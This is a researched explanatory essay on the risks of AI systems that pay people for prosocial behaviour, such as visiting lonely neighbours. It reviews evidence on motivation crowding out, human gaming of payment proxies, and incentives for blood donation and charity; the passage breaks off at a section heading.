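# Risks of AI systems that pay people to behave in ways judged prosocial

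## What it means for an AI system to pay for good behaviour

An AI system that pays for good behaviour observes what people do, judges how good it is, and gives them money or other benefits accordingly. It is a kind of *AI allocator*, an AI system that decides who receives benefits and how much. *Prosocial behaviour* is conduct that benefits other people or the community. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review of research on rewarding such conduct, lists donating blood, cleaning beaches, assisting the elderly and working in soup kitchens as examples. Demand for this help often exceeds supply. The economic argument for paying is that helping has costs, and a reward can make up for them when goodwill alone is not enough.

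Organisations paid for good deeds, and critics objected, long before AI. In 1970 the social scientist Richard Titmuss argued that paying blood donors drives out people who would have given for altruistic reasons. Payments from an AI system could likewise weaken the motives they reward. People might also satisfy the system's measure of good behaviour without doing any good, and steering their conduct toward a score might leave them less room to live by their own values.

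### A loop of five steps

Take a city council that wants fewer old people to be lonely and gives an AI allocator a budget for the purpose. Ines, an invented resident, already spends most Sunday afternoons with her neighbour Mr Holm, who is 84 and lives alone. Her visits would pass through a loop:

1. Someone chooses a goal. The council settles on reducing loneliness among residents over 75.
2. The system observes conduct. An app on Ines's phone logs how long she stays and, with Mr Holm's permission, records the conversation.
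3. A model judges the conduct, scoring the transcript for warmth and attention.
4. The system pays. Ines receives, say, €8 for an ordinary visit and €12 for a good one.
5. Someone revises the rule. The council, or the system itself, looks at how residents responded and changes what earns money, and the next Sunday's visit falls under the new rule.

The council cannot observe loneliness directly, so it pays for a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the good it wants. Here the proxy is logged time plus a warmth score. *Gaming* means raising the measured score without producing that good. Ines could game the system's observation by leaving her phone on Mr Holm's kitchen table and going shopping, or game its judgement by staying and learning which phrases the model scores as warm.

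Step four makes the money a *conditional payment*, one that a person receives only if they behave in a specified way, and this can threaten their motive. Ines has been visiting out of *intrinsic motivation*, meaning that she wants to do it for its own sake or because she thinks it right. Once €12 arrives every Sunday, she and Mr Holm may both start to think of the visit as a small job. *Crowding out* is a fall in non-monetary motivation that a payment causes. Payment can also strengthen such motivation, which is called crowding in. Visits become rarer only if the lost motivation outweighs the incentive of the money. The council could therefore see more visits while the wish to visit shrinks, and learn of the loss only when the budget runs out. IZA World of Labor reports that surveys and laboratory experiments have tended to find harm from rewards, while studies of actual behaviour have mostly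 found that rewards work. The review treats a different side effect as more pressing: people may move effort from an unrewarded good deed to a rewarded one, so Ines might drop her evening at the soup kitchen.

*Autonomy* is governing one's own life by reasons and values one can endorse on reflection. It is at stake as soon as the council decides what a good visit is and pays for it. A more ambitious council might pay by a *flourishing metric*, which measures how well a person's life is going in areas such as health, relationships, meaning and character. The council would then be judging most of what Ines does. Payment need not reduce her autonomy. If she had always wanted to visit more often but could not afford the time off work, the money helps her live as she already meant to. But she could lose autonomy if she begins choosing her friends by how they score on the metric.

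### Wages, unconditional income and punishment

An agency carer might do exactly what Ines does, on the same Sunday, for more money. The agency sells a service, and the buyer cares little why the carer came. The council wants neighbours to look in on each other and to keep doing it, which makes crowding out a much bigger problem for its scheme than for the agency.

AI systems already supervise waged work. Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses, runs a San Francisco shop through an agent named Luna, which hired two full-time workers (Fortune, 2026). Luna monitors them through security cameras. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Luna tightened the staff handbook's rules on phone use after observing a worker on the phone during a slow hour. Luna therefore observes the workers, judges their behaviour and revises the rules. But Andon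 Labs employs them and guarantees their wages, so their basic income does not depend on how Luna judges their behaviour on a given afternoon.

Payments for good behaviour can still be hard to distinguish from wages. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary on AI hiring, argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies what a worker must do, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee. If a council told Ines when to arrive, how long to stay and what to talk about, she might count as its employee.

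Unconditional income goes to people whatever they do, so it needs no proxy and no judge, and Ines could not earn more of it by faking a visit. Punishment takes something away for bad conduct, whereas under the council's scheme Ines goes without the €12 if she stays at home. That difference depends partly on how the offer is presented. In *The Algorithmic Assignment of Incentive Schemes*, Opitz, Sliwka and colleagues (2023) offered some online workers a dollar if they scored at least 2,000 points in a keyboard task, and others a dollar unless they scored fewer. The two contracts are identical, but the version worded as a loss produced the highest average output of the six schemes they tried. The difference also shrinks as people come to depend on the money. A household that pays its rent out of visit bonuses will experience a low score as a fine.

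### What AI adds to older reward schemes

Older schemes mostly counted things such as steps, hours or donations. Judging whether Ines listened to Mr Holm used to need a trained person, and no council could afford one for every visit. Language models can make this sort of judgement cheaply. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's scores for conflict resolution and project management with those of expert raters, using conversations in which 188 people worked through group tasks with AI teammates. The model rated each of a person's turns 20 times. If any of the 20 ratings found no evidence of the skill, the turn did not count; otherwise it received the most frequent score. A regression fitted to the human ratings then turned these scores into one for the whole conversation. The model agreed with the experts about as well as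 the experts agreed with each other.

The council should be careful about applying that result, because the model that played the teammates steered the conversations to bring out the skill. For instance, it would start a conflict and keep it going until the participant had dealt with it. Conversations without steering yielded less evidence, and Mr Holm will not start a conflict so that a visitor's skill can be measured. As for warmth, *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) found that people tended to prefer whichever of two conversations a model had scored as more empathic. Each extra point of difference in the score raised the odds of that preference by about 15 percent. That relationship is real, but it is weak evidence for deciding whether one visit deserves €8 or €12.

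AI also makes it practical to tailor payments to each person. In a second experiment, Opitz and colleagues let an algorithm choose each worker's scheme from survey answers about personality and preferences. These workers produced 29.3 percent more than workers on a fixed wage, compared with 23.9 percent more when everyone got the single best scheme. The extra gain came mainly from people who had also taken part in the first experiment, so it may not carry over to newcomers. According to Workplace Insight's *If you want to increase productivity, let an algorithm decide the incentives*, the algorithm assigned more altruistic workers more often to a scheme that added a donation to Doctors Without Borders to their own pay. A system can therefore identify altruistic people and use their altruism to influence them.

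A trial in India shows the awkward problem that tailoring creates for someone like Ines. J-PAL's *Exercise Incentives to Encourage Adults to Walk More in India* reports that the government of Tamil Nadu had paid people to exercise, and that more than half of the money had gone to activity they were already doing. In the new trial, with 6,882 adults, one group received 20 rupees for each day they reached 12,000 steps, and walked 528 steps a day more than people who got only a pedometer and encouragement. Another group chose a daily target of 10,000, 12,000 or 14,000 steps, for 16, 18 or 20 rupees respectively, and walked 420 steps a day more than the first group. *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy* (Dizon-Ross and Zucker, 2025) reports that this choice increased the incentive's effect by 80 percent at no extra programme cost.

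Ines already makes her Sunday visits without being paid. An allocator trying to get the most new visits for its budget would therefore offer her less than a neighbour who never visits anyone, or demand more from her for the same money. That seems unfair, and it gives her a reason to hide how often she already visits. Dizon-Ross and Zucker used a menu partly to avoid this problem. People sort themselves by what they choose, so the scheme does not need past data that they might manipulate.

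The payment rule can now change as fast as the data come in. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), on how researchers should pay participants in studies of human–AI decision-making, describes algorithms that adapt rewards during an experiment to the way participants behave. The best evidence that quick revision doesn't prevent gaming, even if a system can close each loophole as people find it, comes from Kenya. In what is probably the closest field test of the whole loop, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to an algorithm's predictions about them. For example, some of the 1,557 participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the algorithm predicted that they had a high income.

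In their model of a single behaviour, a person would normally do an amount x₀, the rule pays b for each unit, and moving to a different amount x takes effort or inconvenience worth ½c(x − x₀)². The person's best choice is x = x₀ + b/c. If b is 4, behaviour moves by one unit when c is 4 and by four units when c is 1. The behaviours that are easiest to change therefore move most, and a rule that relies on them goes wrong as soon as it comes into force. In one simulation, retraining the rule on all the data so far took more than a thousand successive rules to come near a stable point. Retraining on only the latest round never reached one, because the rule kept swinging between heavy and light weight on the easily faked behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues did better by estimating in advance how hard each behaviour is to fake and giving less weight to the easy ones. When people knew the rule,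 standard methods lost 23 percent of their predictive performance and this method lost about 8 percent.

The parallel with the council is imperfect because the researchers in Kenya wanted to guess what people were like, while the council wants to change what people do. An extra hour that Ines spends with Mr Holm because of the money may be a perfectly good hour. But the formula describes a real extra hour and a fake one equally well, so the council can't tell from a rise in logged time which it has paid for.

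### Software that already pays people

AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out a task using other software, can already pay people for work. RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents hire people for physical tasks, launched on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. An agent searches profiles by skill, location and price, posts a task and pays when the work is done. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles on its homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, and says payment stays in escrow until the hirer approves proof of the work.

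It is hard to tell how much of the hiring is done by AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on 20 February 2026 and found that 99 of them (32.7 percent) had come through programmatic channels, which let software post tasks without using the website. As they point out, a person can also use these channels, and a bot can operate an ordinary browser, so the figure is not a count of autonomous agents. Some accounts do look automated, including one that posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. The median pay was $25 per worker, and people had filled fewer than 3 percent of the 12,049 places on offer. A WIRED reporter who put himself up for hire earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

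Most of what RentAHuman advertises is ordinary errands and odd jobs. Semafor, citing WIRED, lists counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100. Of these examples, the closest to a good deed is a request, mentioned by JURIST, to find a thirsty-looking tree and water it. Even then, the payment was for watering the tree. The proof had to show only that the job was done, and nobody scored the person for public spirit. RentAHuman shows that software can find people, instruct them and pay them, but it does not reward virtue. A system in which a model judges the goodness of everyday conduct and pays accordingly is still mostly a proposal.

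The evidence has to come from cases that contain only part of the loop. Charity collectors in Israel, donors in Senegal, and people rewarded for giving blood or getting vaccinated show how money affects an existing willingness to help, but people set those rewards, for acts that anyone could count. A Chinese city gives its residents a civic score, a number or grade for their conduct that brings benefits and penalties. The score reaches much further into daily life, but officials do the judging and the scheme mixes punishment with reward. Cash programmes in New York, Canada and Singapore and a citizen wallet in Bologna attach benefits to listed habits, without a model judging how well anyone performed them. In laboratory games an AI system does divide the money, but it sees only what the players do inside the game. The proposals to pay people for living well are closest to what Ines's council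 has in mind, and they exist mainly on paper.

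## Charity collectors in Israel and donors in Senegal who gave less when paid

A year after Titmuss made his argument about blood donors, the psychologist Edward Deci tested a related idea in a laboratory. The economists Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) describe the experiment in *Pay Enough*. College students played with a puzzle called Soma in three sessions. In the second, Deci paid one group for solving the puzzle and not the other. Everyone played freely in the first and third sessions, and in the third, the students he had paid spent less time on the puzzle than the others. Deci used the time students chose to spend as his measure of intrinsic motivation, and concluded that the reward had reduced it.

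Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, recount a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. Those who drew for a promised reward later spent less of their free time drawing than those who got a surprise reward or none. Gneezy and Rustichini add that, in this line of research, fixed payments that did not depend on performance did not reduce people's interest, and praise increased it. The council's payments to Ines would be expected and would depend on her performance, so they resemble the rewards that did harm. But behaviourist critics objected that the experimenters had usually given a single reward, which can't show how a long series of rewards affects someone. That objection is relevant here because the council would pay Ines every Sunday.

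### Collecting door to door for 1 percent

Gneezy and Rustichini studied how well people performed while money was on offer, whereas Deci studied what people did after it stopped. A few times a year, Israeli high-school students go door to door collecting for a charity. Most households already know about the collection, so the amount a pair of students collects depends mainly on how many doors they knock on. The experiment involved 90 pairs aged around 16. An experimenter told them that the cause was important and that everybody would learn how much each pair had raised. Thirty pairs were unpaid, thirty were promised 1 percent of what they collected, and thirty were promised 10 percent. Each pair had receipts for up to 500 shekels, so a pair promised 1 percent could earn at most 5 shekels.

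| Payment to the pair | Average collected (shekels) | Pairs that collected nothing | Average of the ten best pairs (shekels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 239 | 3 of 30 | 439 |
| 1 percent | 154 | 9 of 30 | 316 |
| 10 percent | 219 | 2 of 30 | 408 |

The students paid 1 percent collected over a third less than the unpaid students. The statistical evidence for this gap was fairly weak, since a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in ten if payment made no difference. The difference between 10 percent and no payment could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that paying 1 percent did harm, and no sign that paying 10 percent helped. Much of the harm came from pairs who barely tried. Among pairs that raised at least 100 shekels, the group averages were 282, 247 and 269, too close to tell apart. Still, the ten best pairs paid 1 percent did clearly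 worse than the ten best unpaid pairs.

*Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the same dip among 160 university students, who received a flat 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from a kind of IQ test. With no extra payment, students averaged 28.4 correct answers. They averaged 23.1 when paid a tenth of a shekel per correct answer, 34.7 at one shekel and 34.1 at three. Unlike in the charity collection, a large enough reward produced better results than no reward.

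Other students had to predict the effect of payment, with their own earnings at stake. Each chose between earning 5 percent of what a random pair of unpaid charity collectors had raised and 4 percent of what a random pair from the 1 percent group had raised. Nineteen of 25 chose the 1 percent group, wrongly expecting the payment to increase donations enough to make up the difference, and 46 of 53 made the same mistake about the test-takers. People who design reward schemes may also assume that a small payment must help at least slightly.

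In *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior*, Asulin, Heller and Munichor (2024) repeated the charity collection with 245 pairs of students. They told the students that the researchers, not the charities, were funding the payments, so nobody had a reason to hold back to protect the charity's money. Pairs paid 1 percent of what they collected again raised less than pairs with no incentive, which makes the original finding much more believable. Students who were instead told that the task was important and offered public recognition collected more than either the paid or the unpaid students. In the original experiment, every pair, paid or unpaid, had heard about the cause and expected publicity, so Gneezy and Rustichini could not have measured how much either one helped.

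FORRT's catalogue of replications also lists a successful 2024 replication of a 2017 study on crowding out in charitable giving, in the entry *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*.

### The arithmetic of a lost motive

An invented example shows how a small payment can work worse than none while a larger one works better. Suppose 100 people could each do a good deed, and each rates the time and trouble it takes at 6. They also value doing the deed for its own sake, and these values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Without payment, people act if they value the deed above 6, so 40 people act.

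Now suppose that any payment, however small, takes 2 off everyone's inner value. Someone who started with inner value v and gets a payment p acts if

v − 2 + p > 6, which means v > 8 − p.

With a payment of 1, only the 30 people with values above 7 act. A payment of 2 brings the number back to 40, but the organiser spends 80 for a result that was free before. A payment of 4 raises the number to 60, so the organiser spends 240 to get 20 more deeds than with no payment. Each additional deed costs 12, three times the payment offered.

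The charity collectors fit this pattern loosely. Their 1 percent payment corresponds to the payment of 1 in the example, and their 10 percent payment is close to the break-even payment of 2. The example also shows why it matters whether the loss is permanent. If the organiser stops paying and the missing 2 comes back, 40 people act again. If it doesn't, only the 20 people with values above 8 act, half as many as before anyone offered money.

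### The fine for late parents

The best-known evidence that a change in behaviour can outlast a financial incentive comes from *A Fine is a Price*, in which Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to wait with any child collected late. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for delays of ten minutes or more. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

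Late pick-ups at the six centres rose from an average of 8 a week before the fine to about 16 while it was in force. The centres dropped the fine without explanation at the start of week 17, and the average over the last four weeks was nearly 19. Lateness did not change noticeably at the four centres without a fine.

Gneezy and Rustichini's study is only indirect evidence about paying people to be good, because it tested a fine rather than a reward, and collecting one's child on time is closer to keeping an agreement than to doing a good deed. They also prefer an explanation in which the parents need not have lost any goodwill. The contract said nothing about lateness, so parents had to guess what would happen if they were late too often. The manager might refuse to keep the child. Once she posted a fine of 10 shekels, they had reason to believe that this was the worst she would do, and they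 remembered this after the fine ended. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019), who set out to retest the finding, describe the more popular interpretation, in which the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy and so displaced their sense of obligation.

Both accounts suggest that ending a scheme may not undo its effects. If Mr Holm's other neighbours learn from the council's price list that a visit is worth €8, they will still know it after the council stops paying.

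### Four ways payment could weaken a motive

A payment can feel like control. According to self-determination theory, developed by Deci and other psychologists, autonomy is one of the needs behind intrinsic motivation, and someone who does a task under pressure from a reward comes to feel it as an obligation. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (2026), a review of research on programmers who contribute to shared software, describes the standard prediction that rewards weaken intrinsic motivation when people find them controlling and strengthen it when they find them supportive. Ines, for example, might welcome a monthly contribution to her bus fares but resent €12 that depends on a transcript. The review also cites a study in which pay did not undermine the motivation of Apache developers.

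Money can also turn a favour into a trade, and Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that this happened with their charity collectors. In their account, unpaid students were helping a good cause and did not compare their effort with a price, while students offered 1 percent were doing a badly paid job. Beyond that point, more money brought more effort, as it would in any job. This would explain why the big change in behaviour came between no payment and a small one.

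Payment may also make it harder to tell whether someone is generous. If nobody pays Ines, her visits are good evidence that she cares about Mr Holm. Once the council pays her, he has to consider that she might have come for the €12. Ines may come to doubt her own motives too. According to self-perception theory, which psychologists used to explain Deci's results, people infer their motives partly from what they did and the circumstances in which they did it. If she remembers taking money for the visits, she may conclude that the money was her reason for making them.

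Finally, people can learn something about a task from an offer to pay for it. If a council has to pay people to visit the elderly, people may infer that the visits are unpleasant. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, think this explanation suits charity or blood donation less well than schools and workplaces, where a parent or employer often knows more about the task or the person's ability. People may also take a payment as a sign that the community urgently needs their help, which would lead to crowding in.

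The explanations overlap, and most experiments on giving cannot separate them, but they lead to different advice. If payment puts Ines off because it feels controlling, the council should give her more say over how she helps. If it puts her off because it turns a favour into a trade, the council should pay her properly or not at all. A secret payment would protect her reputation, but it might still change how she sees her own motives.

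### Bénabou and Tirole's model of generosity and reputation

Bénabou and Tirole turned the explanation about signals into a mathematical model. With slightly simpler letters than theirs, each person chooses how much to contribute, a, so as to make this sum as large as possible:

(v + m·y)·a − C(a) + s·E(v | a, y) − g·E(m | a, y)

The symbols mean the following:

- a is the amount of the good deed, such as hours of visiting.
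- y is the payment for each unit of a.
- v is the value that the person places on contributing for its own sake.
- m is the value that the person places on money.
- C(a) is the cost of contributing in time and trouble.
- E(v | a, y) is observers' best estimate of v, given what the person did and what it paid. E(m | a, y) is their estimate of m.
- s is how much the person cares about seeming public-spirited, and g is how much they care about not seeming greedy. Both weights grow as the deed becomes more visible.

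The first two terms are the standard economic ones, the benefit of the deed minus its cost. The other two are about reputation. Observers see a and y but not v or m, so they must guess how much of the contribution came from generosity and how much from wanting the money. When y is zero, only generosity and concern for reputation can explain the deed. As y rises, wanting the money explains more of it, and observers give less credit for generosity.

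Bénabou and Tirole solve the model for the case in which v and m follow bell curves in the population and the cost is ½k·a², where k sets how quickly costs rise. If v and m are unrelated and nobody minds seeming greedy (g = 0), each person contributes

a = (v + m·y)/k + s/(1 + θ²y²),

where θ is the spread of m divided by the spread of v. The first part grows with the payment, and the second part, the pull of reputation, shrinks. To see the size of the effect, let k, θ and the average m all be 1 and let s be 4. With no payment, average contributions are then 4 above the average v. With a payment of 1 they are only 3 above it, with a payment of 2 they are 2.8 above it, and with a payment of 4 they are 4.2 above it. Over most of the range from 0 to about 3.7, the organiser would do better to pay nothing. The exception is a payment below about 0.3, which helps slightly. But if people mind seeming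 greedy strongly enough, even the smallest payment does harm.

In this model, the payment reduces the credit a person can expect but doesn't change their v, so nobody becomes less generous. If the payment ended and everyone knew it, contributions would immediately return to their old level, which is a more hopeful prediction than if money changed what people care about. The observer in the model can also be the person's own later self, who remembers the deed and the payment but not the feelings behind them. In that case, reputation matters even for a deed that nobody else sees.

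Publicity is an obvious remedy because it raises s, and Asulin and colleagues' success with recognition fits this. Bénabou and Tirole expect it to have limits because some people care much more about their image than others. Once good deeds become very visible, observers start to suspect that people do them for show.

### Donations with a capped bonus in Senegal

A loss of motive is hard to test for because a payment usually also makes the deed more worthwhile, and researchers see only the combined effect. Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?* by using a capped bonus. Between January and April 2024, interviewers visited 104 villages in northern Senegal, and each of the 2,058 people in the final sample played two versions of a donation game.

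In the unpaid version, each participant received 1,200 CFA francs, about two dollars or half a day's farm wage, and decided how much to give to a village school, mosque or health facility that the chief had chosen. The researchers doubled the village's total and handed it over publicly the same day, without revealing who had given what. In the paid version, each participant received 1,000 francs, plus another 200 if they gave at least 200.

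A donor who gives 500 francs keeps 700 in both the unpaid and paid versions. In the paid version, she has 500 left from the original 1,000 and gets the 200 bonus. The village receives the same amount either way. This holds for every gift from 200 to 1,000 francs, so somebody who gives 500 without a bonus has no financial reason to give more or less with it.

Lancker and colleagues assume that people get a "warm glow" from giving, meaning satisfaction in the act itself. A bonus could affect gifts by making them cheaper, by taking away the glow from the part that the bonus covers, or by changing how much glow each additional franc brings. Above 200 francs the bonus no longer depends on the size of the gift, so only a change in the glow from additional francs can alter what people give. In their model the effect comes down to

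dg/db = w/D,

where g is the gift, b is the bonus, w is the change that the bonus makes to the warm glow from one more franc, and D is a positive number that measures how quickly additional francs lose their value, whether the person keeps or gives them. If the bonus dulls the glow, w is negative and gifts fall. Their everyday example is a blood donor who gets paid for one donation a year. The second donation earns nothing either way, but it may feel less worthwhile once the first has become a paid one.

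The 1,792 people who gave between 200 and 1,000 francs in the unpaid version gave 441 on average there and 386 in the paid version, a fall of 13 percent. The bonus did work on the 116 people who had given less than 200, whose average rose from 65 francs to 246. But there were too few of them to make up for the rest, and the overall average fell from 475 to 410. (Part of the overall fall came from the 150 people who had given more than 1,000, which the paid version did not allow.)

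A simpler explanation, that people give away a fixed share of the money in front of them, deserves more weight than Lancker and colleagues give it. Someone who always gives 40 percent would give 480 francs out of 1,200 and 400 out of 1,000, which is close to what the average participant did. Lancker and colleagues reply that such a habit should lower gifts in the paid version whichever version came first, and that they did not see this. How convincing their reply is depends on how one interprets the order of play.

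### Who reacted most, and whether the harm lasted

The most generous people in the unpaid version cut their gifts the most, by up to 37 percent, plausibly because people with a stronger motive have more of it to lose. However, some of this pattern would appear even if the bonus had no effect, because people who happen to give an unusually large or small amount in one game tend to give a more typical amount in the other. *The Interactive Effect of Incentive Salience and Prosocial Motivation on Prosocial Behavior* provides better evidence, from three experiments and a field study of 22,468 people in a university's campaign for donations from former students. Making an incentive more prominent worked better when people had little motivation to help than when they had a lot.

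Gifts also fell more among wealthier and better-educated participants and in villages with grid electricity. These participants may be more sensitive to payment, or their gifts may have fallen more because they gave more to begin with. Lancker and colleagues mention that poorer villagers may also depend more on the school or clinic, and so give for practical reasons that a bonus doesn't affect.

The effect of payment depended heavily on the order of play. Among people who gave between 200 and 1,000 francs unpaid, those who played the paid version second gave about 88 francs less in it than in the unpaid version, while those who played it first gave about 17 francs more. Lancker and colleagues infer that payment reduces giving most when people have already been giving without it, and that the reduction largely disappears once the payment ends. If so, the council should hesitate to pay someone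 like Ines.

The same two numbers have other possible explanations. People may give less in whichever game they play second, perhaps because they have learned how it works. A loss of 36 francs from the bonus and 53 from playing second would fit both results exactly as well. This explanation is also compatible with the habit of giving 40 percent, because the drop in the second game could hide the habit's effect among people who played the paid version first. Alternatively, the bonus may have made people less generous for long enough to affect the unpaid version they played a few minutes later. Both gifts would then be low and the gap between them small.

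The coin tosses meant to decide the order also went wrong. The unpaid version came first for 69 percent of participants, probably because some interviewers skipped the toss and started with the version that was easier to explain. With an even split, the average fall in gifts would have been about 36 francs, or 8 percent, instead of 56. But the fall was 60 francs among the 417 people whose interviewers came closer to an even split. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that gifts fell, weaker evidence that a loss of motive was the cause, and very little evidence about lasting harm. Among studies that followed people for longer, Lancker and colleagues cite one from Uganda that found no harm to conservation behaviour six years after payments ended, and others in which the harm persisted.

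The Senegal experiment was also a game in which participants had not earned the 1,200 francs, and giving some away took no time or effort. They were offered one bonus on one day, whereas a volunteer in a reward scheme might be paid for years. Some reactions are also hard to interpret. In the paid version, a gift of 200 francs cost nothing because the bonus returned all of it, yet 212 people gave less than that. The interviewers thought most of them understood the rules. Some may have disliked the offer, or the interviewers may have been wrong.

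The participants in Senegal also made their choices in private, and a capped reward can have the opposite effect when other people are watching. *Social image, observer identity, and crowding up* (Asulin, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with 670 high-school students, some of whom knew that a friend or an acquaintance would see how much effort they made. Among the observed students, a capped personal reward increased effort beyond the point at which the reward stopped growing. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that payment makes people look less generous, since that effect should be strongest in front of an audience. Asulin and colleagues describe their findings as partly exploratory.

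## Payments for blood donation and vaccination

No one properly tested Titmuss's claim about blood for more than thirty years. The closest attempt was a 1973 questionnaire in which economics students said whether they would give blood at various prices. Mellström and Johannesson then tested the claim with an experiment in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), and researchers have since run several much larger experiments at working blood centres.

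### Swedish students offered 50 kronor

Sweden does not allow payment for blood, so Mellström and Johannesson offered payment for the health examination required to become a donor. The examination took about half an hour, including a bus ride to the hospital. They offered it to 262 students at Gothenburg University who had not given blood in the previous five years. One group got no payment, a second was offered 50 kronor (then about $7), and a third could choose between keeping the 50 kronor and giving it to a children's cancer charity.

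Without payment, 43 percent agreed to the examination, compared with 33 percent with payment and 44 percent with the charity option. The groups were so small that these differences could easily be due to chance. The differences were larger among women, of whom 52 percent agreed without payment, 30 percent with it and 53 percent with the charity option. Among men, about a third agreed in every group.

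Mellström and Johannesson had no hypothesis about men and women beforehand, and they warn that the study was not designed to compare them. A subgroup pattern that researchers notice only in the results is more likely to be a fluke than a pattern they predicted would be. The evidence that payment affected women differently from men was also weak, since a difference that large would arise by chance a little less than one time in ten. But the same pattern appeared among women studying medicine, business and teaching, which supports the finding. They answer "a qualified yes" to whether Titmuss was right, though the results for the students as a whole support something closer to "perhaps".

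The charity option is the most informative part of the experiment. Anyone who took the 50 kronor could have donated it afterwards, but the option let people show, as they decided, that they weren't doing it for the money. Of the 39 who agreed under this option, 29 chose the charity. This fits Bénabou and Tirole's idea that paying people for a good deed makes it less clear that they acted out of generosity. The students' choices were also fairly visible, because those who refused left the room while the others stayed to fill in a form. But nobody in the paid group cited the money as a reason for refusing. Mellström and Johannesson argue that people who help partly to look good would be unlikely to admit it in writing.

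In this experiment, agreeing to an examination was a good, though imperfect, predictor of giving blood. Three-quarters of the people examined at the same times as the students came from the experiment. Of everyone in that group who was approved as a donor, 78 percent gave blood within a year, compared with the usual 60 percent for the region.

A much larger trial in Granada, Spain, which offered no personal payment, supports the charity option. *Matching-Gift Incentives and Blood Donation* (Charness, Cobo-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) covered 344 blood drives and 21,888 participants. At some drives, each attempt to donate brought a pledge to help children in developing countries, and donation rates rose by about 5 percent on average. Pledges of a day's or a week's food worked best. Repeated exposure strengthened the effect, especially among people who had donated under a pledge before.

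### Rewards for people who already give

In *Blood Donations and Incentives*, Goette and Stutzer (2019) studied people who had already given blood without any reward, so they resemble Ines more than the Gothenburg students do. In the summer of 2006, 11,320 past donors in the canton of Zurich received their usual invitation. Some letters included a card promising a 5-franc lottery ticket to anyone who donated, others offered a free cholesterol test worth 15 francs, and others contained only an appeal. The donors didn't know they were part of an experiment. The letters were private and donation was anonymous, so concern about what other people thought can't have mattered much.

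The lottery ticket raised the donation rate by 5.6 percentage points, from 46 percent. The cholesterol test had no noticeable effect, though it cost three times as much. Goette and Stutzer also compared people by how many earlier invitations they had accepted. Among those who had accepted few, the ticket raised the rate by about 8 points, from roughly 30 percent. Among the most reliable donors it made essentially no difference, so the tickets they took were largely wasted. This is still a much better result than the Senegal experiment would lead us to expect, since the most generous people there cut their gifts the most.

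Of every 100 people offered a ticket, about 52 came, and their tickets cost 258 francs. Only five or six of them would otherwise have stayed at home, so each extra donation cost roughly 46 francs. Sending the offer only to people with a poor record would have reduced this to about 24 francs, but, as with Ines, the people who already did the most would have received less than the others.

Donations did not fall in the 15 months after the offer ended, which is some of the best evidence against lasting harm. The comparison is awkward, though, because the blood centres insisted on treating all donors equally, so people who had not heard about the ticket also got one when they donated. Goette and Stutzer therefore compared people who had been promised a reward with people who might receive one as a surprise.

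A surprise reward may itself do some harm. *Rewarding Altruism?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2011) found, in a field experiment with nearly 100,000 people, that those who unexpectedly received a reward were less likely to donate later than those who received nothing. If the same happened in Zurich, both groups could have lost some motivation without any difference appearing between them. The results were more reassuring for rewards that people knew of in advance. *Rewarding Volunteers* (2014), the published account of the same American experiment, found that offers of $5, $10 and $15 gift cards increased donations, with larger amounts working better, and had no long-term effects.

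In most other field studies, rewards increased donations while they were offered. IZA's *Economic incentives increase blood donations without negative consequences* covers 19 rewards that researchers had tried on actual donors in the United States, Argentina, Switzerland and Italy. All but the Zurich cholesterol test increased donations. According to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Blood drives do better with incentives, says UTM professor*, rewards such as T-shirts, coupons and gift cards increased donations by 15 to 20 percent.

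Titmuss also worried that payment would attract people in need of money who were more likely to carry diseases such as hepatitis. A donor who wants the reward also has a reason to lie about their health. *Will There Be Blood?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012), a study of nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives, found that rewards did not increase the share of people whom the Red Cross had to turn away. According to IZA World of Labor, most Red Cross drives that hand out small items give them to everyone who shows up, whether or not they can donate. This may explain the result, because paying for attendance takes away most of the incentive to lie. This solution would be much harder to apply to Ines, because the council wants to reward a good visit more than a poor one.

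The longest-running example comes from China, where three provinces gave frequent blood donors privileges such as free bus travel and free outpatient consultations. BMJ Group's *Findings from China show promise and could be applied in other countries* (2026) describes a comparison with 27 other provinces between 2012 and 2018. Donations were 3.5 percent higher than expected by the end of the second year and 7.7 percent higher by the end of the fifth, and the share of donors who passed the health checks did not change significantly. The larger figure depends on Zhejiang alone, the only province that started early enough to provide five years of data. The provinces also chose to adopt the policy, so something else about them may have raised donations. Still, the results show no sign that donors' motivation declined as the rewards continued.

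### Good deeds that move elsewhere

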